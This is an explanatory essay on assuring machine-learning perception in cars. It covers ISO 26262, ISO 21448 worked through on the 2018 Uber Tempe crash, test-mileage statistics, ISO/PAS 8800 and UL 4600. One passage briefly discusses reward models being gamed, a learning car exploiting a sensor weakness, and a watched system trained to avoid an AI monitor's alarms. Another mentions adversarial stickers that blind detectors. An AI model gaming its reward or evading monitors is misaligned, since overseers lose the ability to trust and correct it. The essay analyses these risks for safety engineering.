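# Assuring safety when a critical component has no formal specification

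## What a specification does in safety engineering, and why perception lacks one

Safety engineering is the work of showing, before a machine goes into use, that it is acceptably unlikely to hurt anyone. Much of this work consists of comparing a part with a written statement of what it must do. The strictest statement of this kind is a *formal specification*, which defines precisely which outputs are correct for every possible input. Engineers can write one for a program that calculates a stopping distance. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) asked what the specification is for a harder task, recognising a pedestrian.

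Nobody has a formal specification for recognising pedestrians. Cars do it using a *learned component*, a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from written rules. Without a specification to check it against, the engineer who has to vouch for such a component must find other evidence.

### Why a list of rules fails

The obvious way to start specifying a pedestrian is to describe the body. Salay and Czarnecki proposed that an object is a pedestrian if it has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, and is standing. This is a sufficient condition, meaning that anything that meets it is a pedestrian (almost always, at least). But many pedestrians don't meet it, such as a person in a wheelchair or one whose head is hidden behind a parked van. So they also tried a necessary condition, one that every pedestrian must meet, which was being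 less than eight feet tall. This rules out lamp posts but not dustbins or dogs. The two rules together don't settle whether something is a pedestrian if it is under eight feet tall and isn't a complete standing body. The height limit is also a matter of judgement. A year earlier, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), a paper on the main safety standard for car electronics, had set it at nine feet.

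More rules would narrow the gap, but they raise what Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. The component receives a grid of pixels, so a rule about legs requires another rule for which pixels count as a leg, and that is no easier to write than the rule for a pedestrian.

Organisations that have had to define "pedestrian" have defined it differently. *nuScenes* (2020), a collection of labelled street recordings for training and comparing detectors, counts adults, children, construction workers and police officers as pedestrians. It puts wheelchairs and strollers under "void", a category it excludes when scoring detectors. ASAM's *Enumeration PedestrianCategory*, part of a standard for driving simulations, includes animals as pedestrians and classes wheelchairs as vehicles. Under the Mass Crash Report Manual, which police in Massachusetts use, a passenger thrown from a car counts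 as a pedestrian if a later collision strikes them after they have come to rest. Each definition suits its own purpose, but none is meant for deciding when a vehicle should brake.

Rules can supply a *partial specification*, which precisely states some properties that correct outputs must have and leaves the rest open. The height limit, for example, will rule out some false alarms but does not help with the wheelchair.

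### Why a training set is no substitute

Developers train a pedestrian detector on a large collection of labelled images, but that collection can't serve as the specification. Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, engineers at the testing company TÜV SÜD and the car-parts supplier Bosch, explained why in their 2012 paper *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, and Salay and Czarnecki built on their argument. A specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, while a collection of examples covers only those examples. Even thousands of hours of recorded driving include only a very small part of all possible driving situations, and nobody has specified what the detector should do in the rest.

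Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate the danger with a curve-fitting example. Suppose an engineer fits a straight line to a set of measurements, and the errors are small. If the process behind the measurements is really a sine wave, the line will be wrong outside the sampled range, whatever its slope, and the engineer cannot tell this from the samples.

A collection may also be unrepresentative, and even a representative one will contain few dangerous situations, because they are rare. The *data card nuScenes* lists 208,240 labelled boxes around adults in that collection, 2,066 around children and 503 around wheelchairs. A detector could miss every child there and still find 99 per cent of the people whom the benchmark counts as pedestrians. Streets also change after the recording. A model's success on its training examples is weak evidence about anything else, because training adjusts the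 model to get those examples right, as far as the learning method allows.

### The V-shaped process and where it breaks

The role of the missing specification is easiest to see in the process that carmakers follow. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 26262, its standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, in 2011. The second edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), uses a V-shaped model of development as its reference.

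Work starts at the top left of the V with the *hazards*. A hazard is a state or event of the system that can lead to harm, such as following another car too closely. For each hazard, the engineers assess the risk and set a safety goal. They then refine the goal into *safety requirements*, which state what the system must do or avoid to meet it. They write these first for the vehicle's functions, then for the technical design, then for hardware and software, and each layer serves as the specification for the layer below. Engineers write the code at the bottom of the V. The right arm consists of tests, first of single modules, then of the assembled software and finally of the whole vehicle. Each test corresponds to the specification at the same height on the left. The automotive safety integrity level, rated from A to D, sets how much rigour the process needs, with D the strictest.

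For software, the standard requires no measured error rate. It relies on a rigorous process to reduce the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after all safety measures have been taken, to an acceptable level. This is reasonable for a conventional program, whose faults are mistakes that careful people can find and remove, but a learned component will make some errors even when everyone has done the job properly.

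The checks along the V are *verification* and *validation*. Verification compares a product with its specification, while validation establishes whether the product serves its purpose in the environment where people will use it. NASA's *Product Validation* describes the difference as whether "the product was done right" and whether "the right product was done", and notes that systems sometimes pass the first check and fail the second. Spanfelner and colleagues give the example of an airbag from a court case. Its designers had, in effect, defined an accident as a certain acceleration in a certain direction. When a pothole produced that acceleration, the airbag fired, although it had been built correctly, and an accident followed.

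A specification therefore does not guarantee safety, but because the airbag's rule was written down, an engineer could have asked in advance which harmless events produce the same acceleration. A learned component has no such rule to examine. Spanfelner and colleagues follow an automatic emergency brake down the left arm of the V. The safety goal is that the brake must not fire unintentionally. One layer down, this becomes a requirement that the brake stay off if the system detects no obstacle. The next layer would have to define an obstacle in terms of camera data, but no such definition is available. Engineers can still check that the learning algorithm runs correctly and that each artificial neuron works, but only tests of the finished system against the safety goal provide evidence about whether the brake will fire unintentionally.

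Salay and Czarnecki propose a partial workaround. They argue that a requirement to detect all pedestrians within ten metres has no complete specification, but a requirement to detect all *obstacles* within ten metres could have one, and ordinary programming with radar and laser sensors could meet it. A car that stops for every obstacle also stops for every pedestrian. They concede that this fails when a collision is unavoidable and the car must choose which of two obstacles to hit. "Obstacle" also seems harder to specify than they suggest. Spanfelner and colleagues hold that the word itself needs further modelling before a machine can use it, and a car that brakes hard on a motorway for a drifting plastic bag creates a new hazard.

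ISO 26262 is also limited in scope to hazards from malfunctioning electronics, and a detector that overlooks a man in a dark coat has not malfunctioned in any ordinary sense. Spanfelner and colleagues wanted the second edition to include such cases, but it still covered only malfunctions. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers *functional insufficiencies*, which are weaknesses in a system where nothing has broken.

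### How much of the standard depends on a specification

Salay and Czarnecki tried to put a number on the loss. By their count ISO 26262 lists 83 software methods, from coding guidelines to types of test, and at each integrity level it highly recommends a method, recommends it or does neither. They took the verification methods and the testing methods and decided, for each one, whether an engineer could still use it under a given condition. The score at integrity level *a* is

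S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

where both sums run over the methods *m* of one type. C(m) is 1 if the method remains usable and 0 if it does not. R(m, a) is 2 for a highly recommended method and 1 for a recommended one. If a level highly recommended one method and recommended two others, and only the first survived, the score would be 2/4, or 0.5, although two of the three methods had gone. Salay and Czarnecki then averaged over the four levels, which hardly differ (the largest standard deviation is 0.03).

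| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the component | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the component | 0.26 | 0.97 |

The 0.97 is unsurprising because most testing consists of feeding in inputs and looking at outputs, which a tester can do even when a component's workings are opaque, as a neural network's are. Losing the specification hurts testing far more, since a tester can no longer derive cases and expected results from the requirements. About half of verification is still possible without a specification, assuming people can read the component's workings. Salay and Czarnecki point out that someone doing a walkthrough of a readable pedestrian classifier could spot bad logic without a specification, because everybody is an expert on what pedestrians look like.

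A neural pedestrian detector has neither a specification nor readable internals, and the table has no row for such a component. Its scores can be at most the lower figure in each column, 0.26 and 0.52, because a method that is unusable without one of these is still unusable without both.

These scores count methods, weighted by how strongly a committee recommended them. They do not measure how many faults a method finds, so a score of 0.52 does not mean that testing is half as good or the car half as safe. In *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020) object that the Waterloo group's work shows which techniques still apply but not how well they catch the new kinds of failure. The scores also depend on two people's yes-or-no judgments about short lists of methods. The standard has only fifteen verification methods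 for software architecture and units, so a different judgment on one of them could shift that score by several hundredths. The figures do show how heavily ISO 26262's methods depend on a specification, which perception lacks.

Salay and Czarnecki proposed requiring the strongest partial specification that anyone can write, rather than a complete one, along with written requirements for the data. Salay and colleagues had already doubted that better data would be enough at the strictest integrity levels. They recommended adding other defences, such as several recognisers with different models and training sets, whose disagreement would reveal a possible miss.

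Standards bodies have moved in a similar direction. Radlak and colleagues report that IEC 61508, the general industrial standard on which ISO 26262 is based, recommended against artificial intelligence outright. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) accepts it, but states that detailed requirements for an acceptably low residual risk are "not possible", because the uses are too varied and the technology changes too fast. It calls for each project to make its own assurance argument, also called a safety case, which gives reasons and evidence that the learned parts are safe. A third edition of ISO 26262 is in preparation. In early 2024, the testing company UL forecast in *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* that the new edition would appear in 2027, with its software part adapted to machine learning.

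### Three things that may be missing

Outside the car, developers now use learned components to make judgements that are harder to define than "pedestrian". An *LLM judge* is a large language model that scores or classifies the output of another system. It may have to decide whether an answer is harmful, which is hard to specify because the same table of painkiller doses is useful to a nurse and dangerous to someone in despair. A *reward model* is a model trained on human preferences whose scores developers use to train another model. It may have to score letters of condolence, though nobody can write out in full what makes one better than another. An *AI monitor* is a model or learned detector that watches an AI system in use and raises an alarm, for instance when a program that carries out computer tasks by itself goes beyond what its user wanted. If the program deletes a folder, the monitor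 may have to judge whether that was the tidying the user asked for or the loss of a year's work.

These components lack a specification in different ways. The pedestrian detector has no written rule, but it mostly has *ground truth*, the answer treated as correct when someone scores a component's output. Ten people looking at a clear photograph will nearly always agree on whether it shows a person, and if they disagree, someone who was on the street could have checked. A tester can therefore count the detector's errors without a rule. Ground truth is less clear in borderline cases, such as the wheelchairs in nuScenes, and labellers overlook things. But it is far more reliable than any labels available for "is this answer harmful?", because careful readers may disagree about the same text and no later measurement will settle the question. An LLM judge's error rate therefore measures how often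 it disagrees with whoever supplied the labels.

A test result also needs a *stable set of inputs* to remain valid. City streets change slowly, and not in response to the detector. A reward model's scores change its own inputs, because training pushes the other model towards whatever scores well, including answers unlike any that people compared. Salay and colleagues describe a similar problem in driving, where a car that learns from penalties for getting too close to other vehicles might exploit a weakness in its sensors so that the closeness never registers. An AI monitor has a similar problem if the system it watches changes, or if training pushes that system to avoid alarms.

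In *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) divided their field in nearly the same way, into test criteria, reference data and test scenarios, and judged that researchers had not sufficiently solved the problems in any of the three. The division matters because each kind of problem needs a different remedy. An engineer without a rule can use partial specifications and labelled tests. More labels help little if the labellers disagree about what is correct. If the inputs keep changing, someone has to keep measuring after release.

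## ISO 21448, worked through on the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact, and its software then behaved as designed. ISO 21448 covers hazards like this one, which arise even though nothing in the car has broken.

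The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the crash, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs it from data the car recorded.

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added a laser scanner, radars and cameras. It was driving itself at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane, just under the speed limit. The road was dry and had street lighting. Herzberg was walking across the road from the median, at a place with no crosswalk.

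The software first classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", then predicted its path from its past positions and a goal typical of its class. A vehicle's goal, for instance, was normally to continue along its lane. The software gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using the positions recorded before the change.

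| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
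| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, directly ahead |

Each time the software relabelled the pedestrian, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways and at first assumed she was standing still. If the label lasted a moment longer, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a car or a cyclist would. Neither prediction put her in the Volvo's path, so the software tracked her for about four seconds without planning to slow down. At 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer around her, but at 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible.

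The software was also not designed to assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted such a crossing from the person's observed speed, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

### One second without braking

Uber had defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not sound a warning when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently without need.

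When it ended, the car was 0.2 seconds from hitting Herzberg. The software checked whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. Braking could not, and Uber had not programmed the car to brake hard just to reduce the severity of an impact. The software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

The braking limits were a problem as well as the delay. Braking that builds up at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². Rough arithmetic from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within both limits from the moment the emergency began would have lowered the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph. A car that reached 7 m/s² at once would have hit the pedestrian at about 18 mph.

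The Volvo also had its own emergency brake, which could detect pedestrians. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the car had no rule for ranking two braking commands. Volvo later simulated twenty variations of Herzberg's walk, and its brake avoided the collision in seventeen and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they probably overstate the brake's performance. But when Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the standard Volvo also either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal.

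### The operator and the company

Uber's main safeguard in an emergency was the person in the driver's seat. Records show that a television show was streaming to her phone throughout the trip, and a cabin camera recorded her looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash, and it named her distraction as the probable cause.

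It also blamed the company. People watch a machine less closely the more reliably it works, an effect known as automation complacency, and Uber had done little to counter it. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two to one. Supervisors had video of the operators but rarely looked at it. The self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. Other contributing factors included Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine, and Arizona's weak oversight of such tests.

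### The crash in the standard's terms

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), defines its subject, usually abbreviated SOTIF, as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazardous behaviour related to functional insufficiencies. The word "unreasonable" is an acknowledgement that some risk will remain, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable.

A functional insufficiency can lie in a system's specification or in its performance. A *triggering condition* is the circumstance in a driving scenario that exposes the insufficiency. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the draft on which national standards bodies voted, describes an *insufficiency of specification* as a specification, possibly incomplete, that leads to hazardous behaviour in combination with a triggering condition. One of its examples is a car that cannot handle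 uncommon road signs because the specification has a gap. An *insufficiency of performance* means that the system cannot do its intended task well enough.

In Tempe, the unstable classification was an insufficiency of performance, because Uber wanted the software to recognise pedestrians and it failed to recognise this one. The missing goal for people away from crosswalks, the rule that discarded an object's past positions, the one-second delay, and the rule against braking merely to soften an impact were insufficiencies of specification. The triggering condition was a person walking a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crosswalk.

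The standard also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and ISO gives a driver's lack of attention to a partly automated car as an example. The operator's phone use fits this category. By this reasoning, the designers should plan for a human supervisor who stops supervising.

The distinction between the two types matters because the remedies differ. Nobody can write a rule that makes a classifier recognise every pedestrian, but engineers can rewrite the rules that act on its output, and Uber mostly did that. After the crash, it changed the software to keep an object's past positions when the label changed, allow for pedestrians who cross anywhere, and brake at once even if braking could only reduce the impact, so a wrong label did less damage. When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the system recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped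 the car in time. The classifier therefore seems to have improved too, though Uber ran the test itself, on a crash it already knew in detail.

This analysis is retrospective. The NTSB did not use the standard's vocabulary, ISO published the first version only in 2019, and the standard applies to cars in series production, whereas Uber's car was a prototype. A triggering condition is also much easier to identify after a fatal crash. Still, Uber could have anticipated jaywalkers, because its training course put operators through encounters with them and operators told the NTSB that they met them routinely. The city later counted 66 pedestrians in a day on that stretch of road, probably more than usual because of a concert nearby.

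### The four areas and the loop

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. Area 1 holds the known scenarios that are not hazardous, Area 2 the known hazardous ones, Area 3 the unknown hazardous ones, and Area 4 the unknown ones that are not hazardous. The goal is to make Areas 2 and 3 small enough. Engineers shrink Area 2 by fixing the system, and Area 3 by discovering scenarios and then dealing with them.

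The Tempe scenario's classification depends on how specifically it is described. If it is described as a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, it was in Area 2 (known hazardous scenarios), or should have been, since Uber knew of such pedestrians. If it is described as the system repeatedly reclassifying a person with a bicycle and discarding her movement history each time, it may well have been in Area 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios). An organisation's training department can also know about a scenario that its software team has not designed for.

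The process starts with a description of the function, its known limits and its operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which it is meant to work. Uber's domain was mapped routes at up to 45 mph, by day or night, without heavy rain or snow. Engineers then identify hazards and rate how severe the harm could be and how well people could control the situation. If both ratings are above zero, they set an *acceptance criterion* for the risk that will remain. After that, they search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and judge whether the system's response to each is acceptable.

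If a response is not acceptable, the engineers modify the function. ISO 21448 lists several ways to do this, and Uber's changes after the crash included most of them. Uber improved the system and restricted the function, resuming tests on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. It also dealt with misuse by putting a second person back in the car and installing a camera that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds. After any such change, the engineers return to the description of the function, because a fix can create a new hazard. For example, braking without a delay might have brought back the false alarms the delay was meant to prevent. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but only at speeds up to 25 mph.

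Engineers test whether the sensors, the planning software and the whole vehicle behave acceptably in known scenarios. They also look for evidence that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough, for instance with long drives on public roads. They then compare the results with the acceptance criteria and recommend for or against release. UL 4600, a separate standard, covers the written argument that supports such a decision. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added a clause that requires the manufacturer to watch for problems in the field after release and resolve them.

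The whole process leads up to the acceptance criterion, but the standard doesn't set its value. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, 2026) lists the usual principles for choosing one. For example, one principle requires the new system to be at least as good overall as what it replaces, and another requires its risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. These principles can give different answers. Pedestrians could reasonably object to a car that saves many passengers but kills slightly more pedestrians, even though it might count as better overall.

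### How long a test has to be

Once a developer has chosen an acceptable rate of some event, such as a fatal crash, the developer needs a *validation target*, which says how much evidence would show that the system meets it. In the simplest case the evidence is a number of hours of driving without the event. If events happen independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in N hours is

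P(no events) = e^(−λN)

To find the highest rate that is still compatible with such a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, set this probability to 0.05:

λ = −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

After N hours without an event, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/N. If the acceptance criterion is one event per 100 million hours, N has to be about 300 million. A hundred cars driving day and night would need about 342 years.

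Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for American roads in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study from the research organisation RAND. Human drivers there caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a trade article on the study. Three divided by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars driving nonstop at an average of 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years.

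The 275 million miles is enough only if no one dies. If one death occurs, the upper bound rises from 3/N to about 4.7/N, and the required distance rises to 435 million miles. The test is also hard for a good car to pass. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would complete 275 million miles without a death only 5 per cent of the time. A car with half the human death rate would pass 22 per cent of the time, and even one that was ten times safer would fail about one time in four.

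Demonstrating a definite improvement can take even more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper from the engineering society SAE, quotes estimates of 5 billion miles for a 20 per cent improvement (RAND), 5 billion for 50 per cent (Volvo) and 30 billion for 99.9 per cent (Mobileye). It objects that all three models rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for records of zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection doesn't apply to the 275 million miles, which are calculated directly from the probability of seeing no deaths.

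By the same formula, Uber's mileage could have proved little about safety. Its cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe loop about 50,000 times, for a total of about 560,000 miles. Even if the software had driven every mile and never changed, the fatality-free record would have shown only, at 95 per cent confidence, that the death rate was below one per 187,000 miles. The human rate is about one per 92 million miles, so a car nearly 500 times as deadly as a human driver could have produced the same record.

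In 2016 the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million miles, Paddock told GlobalSpec, an engineering news site. Commercial fleets have since driven far more, but a large part of those miles came after the cars had gone into service. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had warned that accurate measurement might be impossible until very many self-driving cars were already on the road.

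### The arguments of 1993

Engineers had met this problem in aircraft software long before. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Such software may have to fail less than once in a billion hours, and by the rule above, confirming that rate would take a single computer 3 billion hours, or more than 300,000 years.

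Butler and Finelli then showed that building the system out of several less reliable parts does not shorten the testing. Suppose each of two independently written programs fails once in 10,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million demands, and testers can check each program separately with about 30,000 demands. But the failures may not be independent. In earlier experiments, programs written by separate teams failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. To establish that two programs fail together only once in 100 million demands, testers have to run them together, which takes as long as before. The same problem affects perception, where developers often combine sensors and classifiers. On Mill Avenue, the radar and the laser scanner both failed to identify a pedestrian.

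In the same year Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, reached a similar conclusion from the side of belief in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked how confident a rational observer should be after a long run without failures. If the observer starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate and then sees N hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

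P(no failure in the next t hours) = N / (N + t)

When t equals N, this is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds of a thousand more, but very little evidence about a billion. Anyone who believes after such a test that the failure rate is one in a billion must have believed something close to that beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini considered possible sources of that earlier belief, including good development practice, experience with similar products and formal proof, and judged that none could provide the missing confidence.

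These arguments apply only to failure rates that are very low compared with the time available for testing, such as the rate of fatal crashes per hour of driving. A tester can demonstrate a more modest target, such as one failure per thousand hours, in a few months.

### Simulation, sampling and prior evidence

Nobody has refuted the arithmetic, and people responding to it have looked for evidence other than hours on the road. GlobalSpec's account of the RAND study mentions simulators, scenario tests, accelerated tests, mathematical models and pilot schemes as possible supplements.

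A simulator can run millions of hours in a week, but its results hold only for the simulated world. Volvo's twenty simulated variations of the Tempe crash assumed that Herzberg walked at a constant speed and that the car had ideal sensors. This makes them good evidence about the braking logic but weak evidence about whether a real camera would have detected her in the dark. A simulation also contains only the situations someone put into it. If all the simulated pedestrians had used the crosswalks, Uber could have simulated the Mill Avenue route any number of times without learning anything about jaywalkers.

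Scenario sampling saves time in another way, by skipping the uneventful miles. The crash rate is a sum over types of scenario:

crash rate = Σ (how often scenario i occurs) × (probability of a crash in scenario i)

Suppose that a pedestrian steps out in front of the car once every 1,000 hours, and that the acceptable rate for crashes of this type is one per 100 million hours. The car may then fail in at most one in 100,000 such encounters. By the same rule of three, 300,000 staged encounters without a failure would show this, instead of 300 million hours of ordinary driving. ISO 21448 has annexes on sampling scenarios and on reducing validation testing. But the engineers need to know how often the scenario occurs, and the staged encounters have to resemble real ones in the ways that affect the detector. The calculation also leaves out any scenario that nobody thought of, even if it often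 kills people.

Prior evidence can also shorten the test. In a simple Bayesian model, earlier knowledge counts as M hours of driving without an event, and the upper bound after N further hours becomes 3/(M + N). If the record of an earlier model is worth 200 million hours, a target of 300 million needs only 100 million more. But M is hard to defend. The software changes constantly as engineers find and fix weaknesses, and hours driven by last month's version are only indirect evidence about this month's, since a fix for one scenario can make another worse. Littlewood and Strigini's objection applies in full, because when M is much larger than N, the conclusion depends mostly on what the engineers believed before the test.

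Scenario sampling seems the most useful of these methods for a learned component because it focuses testing where failures are likely. It works best when the list of scenarios is nearly complete.

### Attackers and unknown scenarios

The list is never known to be complete, but developers can estimate how much is missing. A method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good does this by counting the kinds of event that have occurred exactly once. If a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual situations, and 50 of them were the only one of their kind, the estimated chance that the next unusual situation will be of a new kind is 50/10,000, or 0.5 per cent. Developers can use this estimate to decide whether to search further. It doesn't show what the new situation will be or whether the car will handle it, and it assumes that future driving will resemble the driving already logged. Developers can therefore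 estimate the size of area 3 but can't list the scenarios in it, because a scenario is no longer in area 3 once someone has identified it.

ISO 21448 does not cover deliberate attacks, which fall under ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. It also excludes what it calls feature abuse. The 2021 draft gives the example of a driver who fits a fake hand to the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for a real one.

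Attacks should be assessed separately from accidents because all the estimates above depend on how often a condition occurs by itself. A low failure rate in ordinary traffic is therefore no evidence of safety against someone who looks for failures. For example, a pattern of stickers that makes a detector miss a stop sign might occur naturally once in a trillion miles and add nothing measurable to the crash rate, but someone who knows the pattern can put it on every stop sign in a town.

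### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO 21448 mentions machine learning as a source of functional insufficiencies but treats the learned component largely as one more part of the vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification on AI that calls for a safety argument for each project, addresses the component itself. It leaves the analysis of vehicle hazards to the older standards and starts from the safety requirements they assign to a learned component. It also applies to some systems that ISO 21448 does not cover. ISO's example is an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance and does not need to perceive its surroundings.

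Its main additions are a model of how errors arise in AI systems, a method for turning a vehicle-level requirement into requirements on the component, and a life cycle for the data. Developers have to write requirements for a dataset, design it, check it, maintain it, and analyse how gaps in it could cause harm. Abbaspour and colleagues stress that each safety requirement on the component must be traceable to requirements on the data, and vice versa. For Tempe, a requirement to recognise people who cross away from crosswalks would have led to a requirement for recordings of such people, including some pushing bicycles and some at night. The data requirement still doesn't specify what a pedestrian is, but it gives an auditor something definite to check, which a classifier's internal weights do not.

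The specification also covers the time after release. The developer has to monitor the component, re-evaluate the safety argument, and approve a retrained model again before it goes back into cars. This is a sensible way to avoid relying on evidence from an older version, but it can be expensive if models change every few weeks.

Both documents are still in their first editions in late 2026, and ISO is revising both. In July 2026, ISO listed the second edition of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* as a working draft, which is an early stage. Its scope still excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse. ISO has listed ISO/PAS 8800 as "to be revised" since February 2026 and plans to expand it into a series, with one part for general requirements and later parts for particular methods such as machine learning. Work began in June 2026 on a technical report with worked examples,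 which the German standards institute DIN lists as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

### Hazards in parts rated as not safety-relevant

Somebody has to decide that a component needs these methods before they can help. Under ISO 26262, developers make this decision by rating each hazard for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability. High ratings lead to an integrity level from A to D, while low ratings lead to "QM", for quality management, which means that ordinary quality control is enough. Abbaspour and colleagues argue that developers often take QM to mean "harmless" and leave such components out of the SOTIF analysis as well.

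Abbaspour and colleagues consider a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception component checks whether the car is on a suitable road. Suppose the car is on a similar road beside the motorway, and the component wrongly places it on the motorway. The system offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. They rate the severity at 2 out of 3, the controllability at 2 out of 3 and the exposure at 2 out of 4. Under ISO 26262 that combination gives QM, and they add that the driver is responsible for switching the feature on only where it is safe. With an exposure of 4, the same hazard would have reached level B.

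ISO 21448 does not use exposure at this stage. Severity and controllability are both above zero, so the hazard needs a residual risk assessment whether or not it is rated QM. This argument is sound and follows directly from the two rating schemes, but the example does not show that the hazard is large, because Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the risk exceeds the acceptance criterion. The example still points to a real weakness, because the rating relies fully on a driver who may be looking elsewhere, and Uber's design also depended on a person in the driver's seat to catch what the software missed.

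Abbaspour and colleagues then derive requirements for the component in the manner of ISO/PAS 8800, and their figures are an example of how hard this last step is. The component must tell suitable roads from unsuitable ones with at least 99 per cent accuracy and make at most one false classification in ten hours. It must also update its confidence five times a second. If each update counts as a classification, 99 per cent accuracy allows 1,800 errors in ten hours, far more than the one permitted.

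Even the stricter half is much looser than the target they suggest for the vehicle, which is one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one error in ten hours is one error per thousand kilometres, so the vehicle meets its target only if no more than one error in a thousand leads to an undesired event. That fraction depends on the driver, the other sensors and what happens on the road after the error, so a test of the component alone cannot measure it.

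## UL 4600 and the written safety case

The work that ISO 21448 calls for leaves a developer with analyses, test reports and simulation results, and somebody has to decide whether together they justify putting the car on the road. A *safety case* sets out the reasoning for that decision in writing. It contains claims about the system, the reasons for believing them, and the supporting evidence. *We Deliver the Promise of Autonomy* (Fratrik and Nneji, 2020), a presentation by the safety company Edge Case Research, phrases these three parts as the questions "What does safe mean?", "Why do we think it's safe?" and "Where's the data?"

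The nuclear, rail and aviation industries use safety cases to decide which risks to accept. In slides on safety cases for automated driving, Noah Carlson points out that nobody can formally prove a claim such as "our autonomous driver is safe enough to deploy", or establish it by testing alone. Safety cases therefore suit a pedestrian detector, which engineers cannot check against a specification. They can still combine labelled tests, audits of the training data, a second sensor and limits on where the car drives, as long as they explain why the combination is enough. UL 4600 is a standard for judging such explanations when no human supervises the driving.

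### What the standard demands

Underwriters Laboratories, a non-profit standards body related to the testing company UL, developed UL 4600 with Edge Case Research. The principal contributor was Philip Koopman, co-founder of Edge Case Research and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), appeared on 1 April 2020, and by that October its supporters included Uber's self-driving division, according to Fratrik and Nneji. The second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised the requirements for safety cases, hazards, sensors and object tracking. The third edition, dated 17 March 2023, added examples for lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Koopman had expected an update every year or two, but in June 2026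 ANSI, the American standards institute, still listed the 2023 edition as the most recent.

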